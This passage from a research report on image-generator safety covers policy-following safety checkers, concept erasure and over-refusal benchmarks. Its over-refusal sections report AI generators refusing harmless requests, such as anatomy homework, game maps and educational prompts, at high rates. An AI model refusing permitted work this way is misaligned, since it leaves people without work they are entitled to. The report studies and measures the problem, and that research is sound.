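An erasure method can survive later training and still fail under new wording. UCE ranked second in the test with ordinary photographs, but in Xiong and colleagues' test it still generated the erased object for 28% of paraphrases. A developer who releases an open generator would need to test for both, and to repeat the paraphrase test after each update.

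## What makes a safety checker follow the policy as written?

A checker that followed the policy text could catch a forbidden picture however the user had worded the request, and a company could change the rules by editing the policy. Most existing checkers, however, often give the same verdict on a picture whatever the policy. The teams that built PolicyShiftBench and SafeEditBench also trained their own checkers. Song and colleagues trained theirs on pictures whose correct verdict changes with the policy, while Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of having the model imitate labelled answers.

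### Pairs of policies with opposite answers

Song and colleagues made their checker, PolicyShiftGuard, by further training the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. It answers "false" if the picture violates none of the seven policies in the prompt. Otherwise, it answers "true" and gives the number of a violated category.

The first training stage uses 3,000 examples with correct answers. If the nudity policy always came first and had the same number, the model could learn to give that number whenever it saw bare skin, without reading the policies. The training therefore shuffles the order of the policies, their names and their numbered slots, and adjusts the correct answer to match. The model then has to find the relevant policy in the text to give the right number.

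Even with shuffling, the model could ignore a policy's details. It could recognise the nudity policy by its topic and block all bare skin, despite an exception for medicine. The second stage addresses this with 1,908 pairs of examples, in which one policy blocks a picture and the other allows the same picture. For instance, a training policy for a museum's digital archive blocks swimwear, while one for a dating app allows it.

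For each pair, training adds this term to the loss:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the prompt with the blocking policy and q⁻ is the prompt with the allowing policy. The function s is the model's score for the answer "true", and m is the margin by which the first score should exceed the second. This table uses invented scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.5:

| Checker | Score under the museum policy | Score under the dating policy | Difference | Pair loss |
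|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks under both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Allows under both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Responds weakly to the policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Follows the policy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

The first two checkers score both policies alike, so they get the full penalty even though each is right about one policy.

Ordinary training also penalises wrong answers, but a model can reduce that penalty without using the policy. For the checker that blocks under both policies, the ordinary loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.1 = 2.41. Lowering both scores to 0.5 cuts the loss to 1.39, although the model still treats the two policies identically. The pair loss stays at 0.5 because moving both scores by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. PolicyShiftGuard's training combines the two losses and adds terms for choosing correctly between "true" and "false" and for naming the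 right category.

### How much did the pairs help?

Song and colleagues tested the checker on new pictures under 16 policies it had seen in the first stage and 12 it had not seen in training. The Policy Shift Score again counts a pair only if the model gets both verdicts right.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Shift score, familiar | Shift score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
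| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 54.5% | 50.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, first stage only | 88.3% | 67.2% | 83.1% | 57.5% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, both stages | 86.3% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% | 45.4% | 55.9% |

Training raised the 7B checker's average shift score from 4.8% to 72.1%, compared with 50.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. On familiar policies, the checker was almost as accurate as people, who scored 88%. On held-out policies, it scored 69.9%, below both Gemini and people, who scored 90%.

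The held-out shift score is as high as the held-out accuracy, which is surprising because passing a pair takes two correct answers. The two figures probably cover different cases. Nudity, privacy and text in images have only one held-out policy each, so they provide few or no pairs of verdicts on the same picture. These three categories make up 294 of the 1,000 held-out cases, including those for the odd rule about bank identity checks. PolicyShiftGuard probably did much worse on them than on the other four categories, and the shift score would barely reflect that.

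Most of the improvement came from the first stage, after which the 7B model already averaged 70.3%. The second stage raised its held-out shift score by about 13 points but lowered the familiar one by about 9. That is a good trade for a company that often rewrites its policies, but less so for one that rarely does. The 3B model's held-out score instead fell from 52.2% to 50.5%.

Shuffling also had mixed effects. After the first stage, it raised the 7B model's average F1 from 65.7% to 72.9% but lowered its held-out shift score from 67.2% to 57.5%. One stage of plain, unshuffled training therefore brought the model within about three points of the finished checker's held-out shift score, although its F1 was 11 points lower. The published held-out scores are consistent with a test set of about 93 groups of cases, so a three-point gap could easily be chance.

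The evidence is stronger for the pair loss, which compares the two answers directly. When Song and colleagues ran the second stage with it, the 7B model's F1 rose to 76.9%. F1 fell to 59.2%, lower than before the stage began, when they used the same pairs without it, so the extra examples helped only with the pair loss.

Versions trained to reason before answering did worse, with an F1 of 64.6% after both stages, even though reasoning had helped untrained models on the same benchmark. Song and colleagues conclude that training works better when it acts directly on the few words that state the decision. Short answers are also fast, at 0.16 seconds per picture compared with about 6 seconds for Gemini.

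The held-out policies use the same format and underlying list of picture attributes as the training policies, so they aren't entirely new to the checker. SafeEditBench is a tougher test because another team wrote its policies and labelled its pictures. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7% there, compared with 48.7% for the untrained model, so at least part of what it learned carries over to different rules.

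### Describing before judging

SafeGuard-VL, the checker from Piao and colleagues, also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its first training stage teaches it to describe what a picture shows, which is the same under every policy, and includes no verdicts. The researchers collected about 100,000 unsafe pictures from the internet and had the untrained model describe them. These descriptions tended to leave out the unsafe details, so a more permissive model, Gemma 27B, added them and changed as little else as possible. The checker then learned to write the fuller descriptions.

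The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model's verdicts. The model is given a picture and a policy and writes several answers. An answer gets a reward if its verdict matches the label for that picture under that policy. Training then adjusts each reward by comparing it with the others in its group, using the same formula as SafeDiffusion-R1. Suppose six of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0. The right answers then have an adjusted reward of 0.58 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have −1.73 and become less likely. If all eight are right, every adjusted reward is zero and the model doesn't change.

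Reinforcement learning should overfit a single policy less than supervised training does. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce one fixed answer for each example, including its wording and format, and keeps changing the model even after the verdict is right. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model already gives, in any wording that leads to the right verdict, so the model changes less. But if the training data contain only one policy, the model can still get every reward by applying a fixed idea of harm that happens to fit that policy.

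QwenGuard-7B makes a useful comparison because it learned from the same data by supervised training. The version of SafeGuard-VL in this table had only the reinforcement learning stage:

| Test | Untrained model | QwenGuard (supervised) | SafeGuard-VL (reinforcement only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's benchmark, with the policy used in training | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench, with OpenAI's content policy | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
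| SafeEditBench, with five policies | 48.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
| General questions about pictures | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

Reinforcement learning preserved SafeGuard-VL's general abilities and avoided most of QwenGuard's loss on SafeEditBench. It made the model better at recognising harm, but slightly worse at following varied policies than the untrained model. SafeGuard-VL also did worse on PolicyShiftBench, with a shift score of 4.0% compared with 4.8% for the untrained model.

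The experiment with L1, the policy that permits everything, suggests that reinforcement learning may have avoided overfitting partly because it learned so little. Supervised training on L1 had produced a model that always answered "safe". Reinforcement learning avoided this, but it raised accuracy on L1 itself only from 47% to 50%. If the model flags a picture in all of its sampled answers, every answer gets zero reward, so there is no difference to learn from.

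Better training data helped somewhat. Piao and colleagues edited harmful training pictures into nearly identical harmless ones, as they had done for the benchmark, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The SafeEditBench score rose from 45.6 to 49.4, just above the untrained model's 48.7. PolicyShiftGuard, trained on pairs in which the picture stayed the same and the policy changed, did much better. This suggests that varying the policy matters more than varying the picture, though the two checkers also differ in other ways.

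The description stage clearly improved recognition. On UnsafeBench, supervised training on descriptions without the added details gave a score of 53.2. Adding the details raised it to 67.0, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.2. However, UnsafeBench used only one policy, and the main results don't include a SafeEditBench score for the full two-stage checker. It is therefore still unclear whether learning to describe harm also helps a checker follow unfamiliar rules.

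### One question for each condition

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and change how it applies the policy. Zhu and colleagues did this for the forged records, fake interfaces and other harmful documents in FVH-Bench. Their detector checks three conditions and an exception for each of the benchmark's five types of harm. One of their example pictures is a laboratory certificate that declares water safe although the listed measurements exceed the limits. For fabricated evidence, the checks work out like this:

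| Check | The water certificate |
|---|---|
| Content: is this a record or claim that could serve as evidence? | Yes, it reports laboratory results |
| Substantive harm: does anything visible show that it is forged or misleading? | Yes, the measurements contradict the verdict |
| Visual support: does the layout make it usable as proof? | Yes, it has official-looking marks |
| Benign exception: does a clear label, such as "specimen", prevent that use? | No |

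The detector flags a picture if, for at least one type of harm,

content AND harm AND support AND NOT exception

If asked only one general question, the model might miss this certificate because it looks like an ordinary document. The second check requires the model to compare the numbers with the verdict.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 500 generated pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones in similar formats. For the baseline, they gave the same models one general policy covering ten areas of risk and asked for a single verdict.

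| Checker | Share of harmful pictures found |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and request | 43.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one general question | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4, one general question | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, separate conditions | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4, separate conditions | 90.8% |

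A small open model that checked separate conditions found more harmful pictures than GPT-5.4 did with one question. Llama Guard 4 found almost three times as many harmful pictures when it was also given the user's request, so some of these harms are hard to recognise from the picture alone.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conditions, though. If the first check finds nothing, the detector reviews the picture up to two more times, and a further call verifies any violation that a review proposes. These extra reviews can only increase the number of pictures flagged, and the general question was asked without them. The conditions also match the five types of harm that Zhu and colleagues used to build the benchmark, which may make the method look better than it would on other harms.

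Neither the separate conditions nor the general question led to any false alarms on the 200 harmless pictures. With a sample that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The pictures were also fairly easy to judge, since they were everyday guides, notices and interfaces with no deceptive content. A sample phishing message for a staff training course, for example, would have tested the benign exception much better.

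Zhu and colleagues report an average of 1.57 model calls per picture. But clearing a harmless picture takes at least three calls, because both reviews have to run. In a service where most pictures are harmless, the average would be close to three or higher.

### Checkers that read the policy

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method meant to make language models reason about policy text. A model first reasoned about the relevant rules and wrote answers with the safety policy in its prompt. OpenAI then trained the model on the good answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning with a judge that could see the policy. The method trains the model on the content of the rules as well as on verdicts, but the rules are stored in the weights, so changing the policy requires more training.

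Newer open checkers receive the policy with each request instead. One of them is Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters for text and pictures, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it accepts policies in plain language and runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. It answers a yes-or-no question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence. If z_yes and z_no are the model's scores for the two answers, the final score is

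s = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

and Shieldstral flags the content if s is above 0.5.

*Shieldstral*, the technical report by Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), describes training data that resemble PolicyShiftGuard's pairs. The same violent text appears once with a question about violence, answered "yes", and once with a question about a related harm that it doesn't contain, answered "no". A model that has learned only to separate safe from unsafe content gets one of the two wrong.

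Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on a test with categories that differ from those in its training data. OpenAI's open checker gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which reasons about the policy before answering, reached 94.1% but has almost seven times as many parameters. Much of Shieldstral's result comes from training pairs generated by a language model, which raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% in an earlier comparison on validation data.

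This test used only text, and each question concerned a single kind of harm, whereas a real policy has many categories and exceptions. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral Bluesky's full policy, it flagged 34% of randomly chosen posts, while people flagged 2.7%. About 93% of its flags were wrong. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its general Mistral counterpart.

The training pairs may explain this. In Shieldstral's pairs, the answer changes because the second question is about a different harm, so the model can answer both correctly with a fixed definition of each harm. In PolicyShiftGuard's pairs, the subject stays the same but the rule about it changes, as happens when a policy contains an exception. The form of the question may also matter, because Shieldstral was trained mostly on short, specific questions. Asking Shieldstral about one rule at a time, as Zhu and colleagues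 did with their detector, might work better, but neither team tested this.

Adding policy text to the training data isn't enough by itself either. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a small checker with 0.6 billion parameters trained this way improved from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with policies similar to those in its training data, but only slightly on two other benchmarks.

The image monitor in OpenAI's safety stack is another model trained to reason about policies. The Images 2.5 card reports how often images that broke the policy got past the whole stack, but not whether the monitor's verdicts change correctly when the policy does. The rate was low, which could come from careful reading of the policy or from a fixed idea of harm that closely matches OpenAI's rules.

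### When the text allows two readings

Even a checker that reads every rule can disagree with another careful reader. Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, to justify their verdicts on Bluesky posts by citing the parts of the policy that supported them. Each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules at least once.

The two models cited similar rules when they reached the same verdict, but often relied on different parts of the policy when they disagreed. For posts that Gemma 4 called rude and Qwen3.5 called safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, but their agreement with each other was only fair (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

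Further training can't settle such cases unless someone decides what the policy means. A company could add a clearer rule or give the checker examples of past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues tried replacing the detailed rules with ten past decisions for each label. Gemini 3.5 did about as well with the examples (F1 of 0.59) as with the full policy (0.60). Gemma 4 fell from 0.52 to 0.47 and ran about 6.5 times more slowly, because it had to process all the example pictures each time. The Qwen models also did worse with examples. The past decisions came from Bluesky's moderation system, which had missed many violations, so better examples might have helped more.

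### Could a better checker train a better generator?

A checker can block a bad picture, but it could also supply the reward when a developer trains the generator. For each request, the generator would draw several pictures, and the checker would give each one a score s for how likely it is to break the policy. The reward could be

r = (1 − s) + λ · match

where "match" measures how well the picture fits the request, and λ sets how much that counts. Without the second term, the generator could earn full marks by drawing an empty room every time.

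This would address a weakness in the training methods described earlier, which use the policy only to choose examples. The greeting-card company could give the checker its rule against spiders "in any visual style", and the generator would lose reward for a cartoon spider even if no one had prepared a cartoon training example.

None of the papers on these checkers tests whether training a generator on a checker's verdicts improves the generator. Better verdicts don't guarantee a better generator, because it would also learn from the checker's mistakes. If the checker misses spiders drawn as line diagrams, training will reward those diagrams, and the generator may start to produce more of them. A checker's average accuracy on a fixed set of pictures doesn't show how many such mistakes a generator would learn from.

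A direct test would train two copies of one generator on the same policy and requests. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B would supply the reward for one copy, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which was built from it, would supply the reward for the other. People would then give both copies reworded requests that neither had seen in training and compare the resulting pictures with the written policy.

Even if the better checker gave better results, the trained generator would still have only one policy in its weights. To follow a new policy without retraining, it would need to take the policy text as input and to have been trained on the same request under policies that require opposite answers.

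## What does wider protection cost people with legitimate requests?

The easiest way to stop reworded requests is to refuse everything that is close to a policy category. If the greeting-card company's system refused every picture with thin legs, webs or dark corners, hardly any paraphrase of "spider" would get through, but customers also couldn't get pictures of crabs, lace or most Halloween scenes. A real product that refused everything close to nudity, violence or hate would be useless for anatomy lessons, war reporting, the history of fascism and a good deal of art.

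The unsafe rate doesn't measure how wider protection affects people with legitimate requests. Suppose two systems each receive 10,000 requests a day. Of these, 100 are forbidden, 300 are allowed but similar to forbidden ones (a picture of a spider plant, or a labelled diagram requested from a school account), and 9,600 are ordinary.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests that end in a spider | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
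| Allowed requests near the line, refused | 15 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0 of 9,600 | 0 of 9,600 |
| Unsafe rate | 5% | 5% |
| Over-refusal, all allowed requests | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| Over-refusal, requests near the line | 5% | 60% |

Almost all of System B's over-refusals affect people like the biology teacher, whose daily work involves allowed requests that closely resemble prohibited ones. Averaging over all allowed requests makes the problem look minor, so a useful test of over-refusal has to concentrate on requests like the teacher's.

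### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether image generators refuse harmless requests, using 4,600 prompts in nine categories. For seven categories, the prompts began as questions that language models tend to refuse by mistake, such as a request for James Bond's driving licence number. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned these into image prompts and wrote variations. For the other two categories, violence and discrimination, it wrote prompts from scratch because the existing questions were too mild. It then removed prompts that had become harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category and agreed with more than 92% of its "harmless" labels in each.

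The last step kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so the refusal rates below are much higher than everyday users would see. For comparison, Gemini also rewrote harmless prompts into 1,785 harmful ones.

The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each system refused, and rows near the bottom show the same for harmful prompts. Cheng and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 both through OpenAI's API and inside ChatGPT.

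| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy of organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
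| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Average, harmless prompts | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| Average, harmful prompts | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| Difference | 19.5 | 38.7 | 24.6 | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but the last row suggests it isn't fixed. Through the API, DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. Cheng and colleagues credit its language-model text filter. FLUX1.1 Pro relied on a check of the finished picture.

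Some refusals seem to have had little to do with harm. In the category of illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4% respectively. One refused prompt was for a video-game scene about smuggling, while its real-world counterpart was accepted.

Other refusals may have been correct under the company's own rules. For example, the benchmark counts educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, but a company may not. Depending on the system, between 5% and 11% of the harmless prompts also produced pictures that at least two of three AI judges rated harmful.

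Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal by having Gemini rewrite harmless prompts in two categories, illegal activities and sexual content. For illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 74% to 3%. But people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. At most about 44% of Imagen 3's users would therefore have received the picture they wanted, whereas it had accepted 52% of the original prompts. ChatGPT's users would still have gained, since it had accepted only 26%. For sexual content, 66% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, but Imagen 3 still refused half of them and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 42%.

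Rewrites that added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, usually preserved the meaning better than those that replaced the sensitive words. But anyone can add the same context to a harmful request.

### Do newer generators refuse less?

Newer models have replaced all the generators in this test, and the more recent figures come mostly from studies with other aims. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied stereotypes by sending generators 1,831 neutral prompts three times each. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of these requests. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%, with higher rates in the race (44%) and religion (30%) categories.

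Nano Banana 2 refused only 3% of the requests for forged records, fake interfaces and similar material in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. It failed to answer neutral prompts about seven times as often. GPT Image 2 showed the opposite pattern, failing to answer 0.3% of neutral prompts and refusing 5.4% of harmful ones.

Some of Nano Banana 2's missing pictures may not be safety refusals. One of the prompts was "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order", and Dai and colleagues saw the model return text instead of a picture in its chat interface. The model may have treated some of these odd prompts as requests for a written description. This would explain the bartender prompt better than the large difference between categories.

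*CuRe* (2025), an older study of how well generators depict different cultures, also found that failures were concentrated in prompts about people. DALL·E 3 produced pictures for at least 94% of the prompts about architecture, food, fashion and celebrations but only 33.5% of those about people. *CuRe* attributes the missing pictures to DALL·E 3's safety filters.

GPT Image 2 also mistakenly refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, according to *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive storytelling. This single case is little evidence of how often the model makes such mistakes. Across the models tested, some refusals disappeared on a second attempt, and others only when the researchers added that the content was fictitious.

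OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 doesn't establish how wider protection affects people with legitimate requests, because all its rates come from prompts meant to produce violations. Most of those prompts ended in a safe picture, whereas Lee and colleagues had found that most of GPT-5's harmless results came from refusals. A safe picture is usually more helpful than a refusal, but it may still not be what the user needed. If a medical illustrator asks for an open wound and receives a bandaged one, refusal rates don't include that failure.

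### What the usual quality scores miss

Safety fine-tuning can also damage pictures unrelated to the policy. Researchers usually check for this with FID and CLIPScore. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, without considering the prompts. CLIPScore measures the overall similarity between a picture and its prompt. Both can miss errors in detail, such as a picture of two dogs when the user asked for three.

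In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test called TIFA. It breaks 4,081 prompts into 25,829 questions about details such as objects, colours, numbers and positions. A vision-language model tries to answer them from the picture, and the TIFA score is the percentage it gets right.

All the models in this table started as Stable Diffusion 1.4. DES and AdvUnlearn retrain the text encoder so that sexual prompts get harmless embeddings. SAGE is the method Yousaf and colleagues propose. The unsafe rate is an average over five sets of sexual prompts, most of them designed to get past safeguards.

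| Method | TIFA, all | TIFA, food | TIFA, counting | CLIPScore | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.3 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 26.5 | 67.6% |
| Keyword steering | 73.9 | 82.3 | 63.0 | 25.5 | 59.8% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 26.0 | 18.1% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 23.8 | 7.4% |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 23.9 | 0.4% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 61.1 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

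DES is the clearest case of hidden damage. Its FID improved from 17.2 to 16.2 and its CLIPScore fell by only one point, but it lost 13 points on questions about food. CLIPScore was almost the same in every category of prompt, so it did not show that the damage was greatest for food.

The usual scores reveal more of the damage to legitimate requests than the paper's title suggests. CLIPScore ranks these methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and keyword steering. A developer could have used it to see that MACE and AdvUnlearn did considerable damage, but not which requests were affected.

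### Why do harmless prompts suffer?

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to what they call semantic collapse, in which the embeddings of harmless prompts move closer together and change neighbours. They measure the spread of B prompt embeddings, each scaled to length 1, as the average squared distance from their mean:

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Suppose "two dogs" has the embedding (1, 0) and "three dogs" has (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and S is 0.5. If training moves them to (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), S falls to 0.23. The unchanged image network now receives more similar inputs for the two requests, so it is more likely to confuse them.

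The second measure compares the lists of each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after training. It is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If three of five neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

DES kept 80% of the original spread and AdvUnlearn about 72%, in line with their TIFA scores. Within DES, the food prompts kept only 68%. Across DES's categories, the drop in TIFA correlated at −0.86 with the remaining spread and at −0.90 with the overlap between neighbours. These correlations don't prove that the collapse caused the errors, so trying to prevent the collapse gives better evidence.

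SAGE adds two terms to the DES training loss:

spread loss = max(0, S_old − S_new)

neighbour loss = 1 − correlation between the old and new similarities of neighbouring prompts

The first term penalises the encoder only if the embeddings contract. The second preserves the relative similarities of each prompt's 15 nearest neighbours.

Keeping the old arrangement can also keep traces of the forbidden concept. SAGE therefore adds the embedding of "nudity" to the new embeddings before it compares them with the old ones. In a smaller test, removing this step raised the average unsafe rate from 1.1% to 4.3%.

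With both terms, SAGE recovered most of what DES had lost while keeping nearly the same unsafe rate. On 100 long prompts averaging 66 words, it scored 53.0, compared with 44.5 for DES and 56.1 for the unmodified model. This supports the explanation for methods that retrain the text encoder, but the explanation can't account for MACE, which lost almost 14 TIFA points by changing the image network.

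The results were weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where SAGE lost 3.4 TIFA points and still had an unsafe rate of 12.2%. On the same model, AlignGuard lost 3.2 points and had an unsafe rate of 36.5%.

SAGE also became less useful when Yousaf and colleagues extended it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to cover violence and illegal activity as well as sexual content. Its CLIPScore fell from 26.3 to 24.9. They measured the usefulness of this version only with CLIPScore, which their own paper shows can hide damage.

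### Losing the neighbours of an erased concept

Concept erasure does more predictable harm to concepts related to the erased one. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, to measure this harm. For example, they erased "cat" and then asked for tigers, or erased Van Gogh and asked for Cézanne. They also erased one concept from pairs that often occur together, such as the sun and the moon.

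This table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested concept. A good method would score low on synonyms of the erased concept and high on its neighbours.

| Method | Synonyms of erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
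| AdvUnlearn | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| MACE | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| Receler | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE left similar objects intact but also failed to remove most of the synonyms. Receler removed far more synonyms than ESD and did about the same damage to similar objects, so a better method can improve the trade-off. But of the five methods, Receler did the most damage to other artists' styles, which overlap more than the shapes of animals do.

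When a model could still draw concepts related to the blocked ones, the pictures often looked worse. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that the training was meant to leave unchanged. Even with UCE, the gentlest method, participants preferred the original model's pictures for quality and saw fewer distortions in them.

When the researchers erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list of concepts to preserve, pictures of those animals improved, but cats gradually returned as the list grew. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms reduced visible flaws in related pictures, with a quality score of 78.3% compared with 71.9% for erasing the concept alone. Wider erasure can therefore do less damage if the additions belong to the same concept.

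### One policy for everyone, or limits that vary?

Part of the conflict arises because a company applies one boundary to people with different needs. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives the example of a medical educator who needs accurate anatomy and a parent who wants a stricter filter than most adults would accept. Any single boundary will be too strict for the educator or too loose for the parent.

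The paper's method, PSA, uses a small added network to feed the image generator a profile of the user alongside the prompt. The researchers invented 1,000 users with different ages, genders, religions and states of health, and used GPT-4.1-mini to infer which categories of content each would want to ban. Like AlignGuard, PSA trains on preference pairs, but its labels depend on the user. For a violent prompt, the preferred picture is the safe one if the user bans violence and the violent one if the user allows it.

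On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, automatic classifiers flagged 58.0% of the unmodified model's pictures on the main test. The rate was 39.0% with the most permissive of five sample user profiles and 9.6% with the strictest. Pictures made with the permissive profile also scored higher for visual appeal than those made with the strict one (6.05 against 5.51).

PSA followed individual limits less reliably. Its pictures satisfied the user's profile in 68% of cases, compared with 57% for the best method that put the profile into the prompt. No real users took part. GPT-4.1-mini both invented the users' preferences and judged the results, so the test partly measures agreement with that model's guesses about what, for example, a religious or ill person would want to see. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version that received only demographic details satisfied 38% of profiles,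 while one that received only the list of banned and allowed categories satisfied 51%. The researchers recommend that real products let people choose their settings, because inferring them from demographics risks stereotyping.

The case for a single policy is strongest where a picture harms someone other than the requester. A user's own tolerance is a reasonable guide to how much gore to show them, but not to whether they should be able to make forgeries. PSA so keeps illegal activity, intellectual property and political content outside the personal settings, and the researchers want a universal minimum of protection against material such as child sexual abuse. Yet PSA lets users decide about hate and harassment, where the victim is usually someone else. A single policy is also easier to test and explain, and it gives users no reason to pose as someone more permissive. Variable limits need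 some check on who is asking, such as the greeting-card company's registered school accounts.

Limits already vary between products. ChatGPT refused far more requests than the API, though both used the same generator. Cheng and colleagues suspect this was because OpenAI had set stricter filters for the general public. OpenAI also offers parental controls for its text chat. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that a child's account blocked some questions about anatomy homework, history that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. Prompts that contained a category's keywords were the most likely to be wrongly blocked, even when they were clearly educational. The stricter limit for children did not make the system better at telling harmful questions from legitimate ones.

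Limits that vary by user would also require separate tests of over-refusal, because the same refusal can be right for one user and wrong for another. Cheng and colleagues showed a way to produce these tests. They changed the instructions for their copyright prompts to fit a stricter policy that allows only works by authors who have died, and the language model wrote prompts about *Hamlet*, Mozart and Van Gogh instead of proprietary software and video-game assets. A company with five user profiles would need five sets of prompts, each including harmless prompts that come close to breaking that profile's policy.
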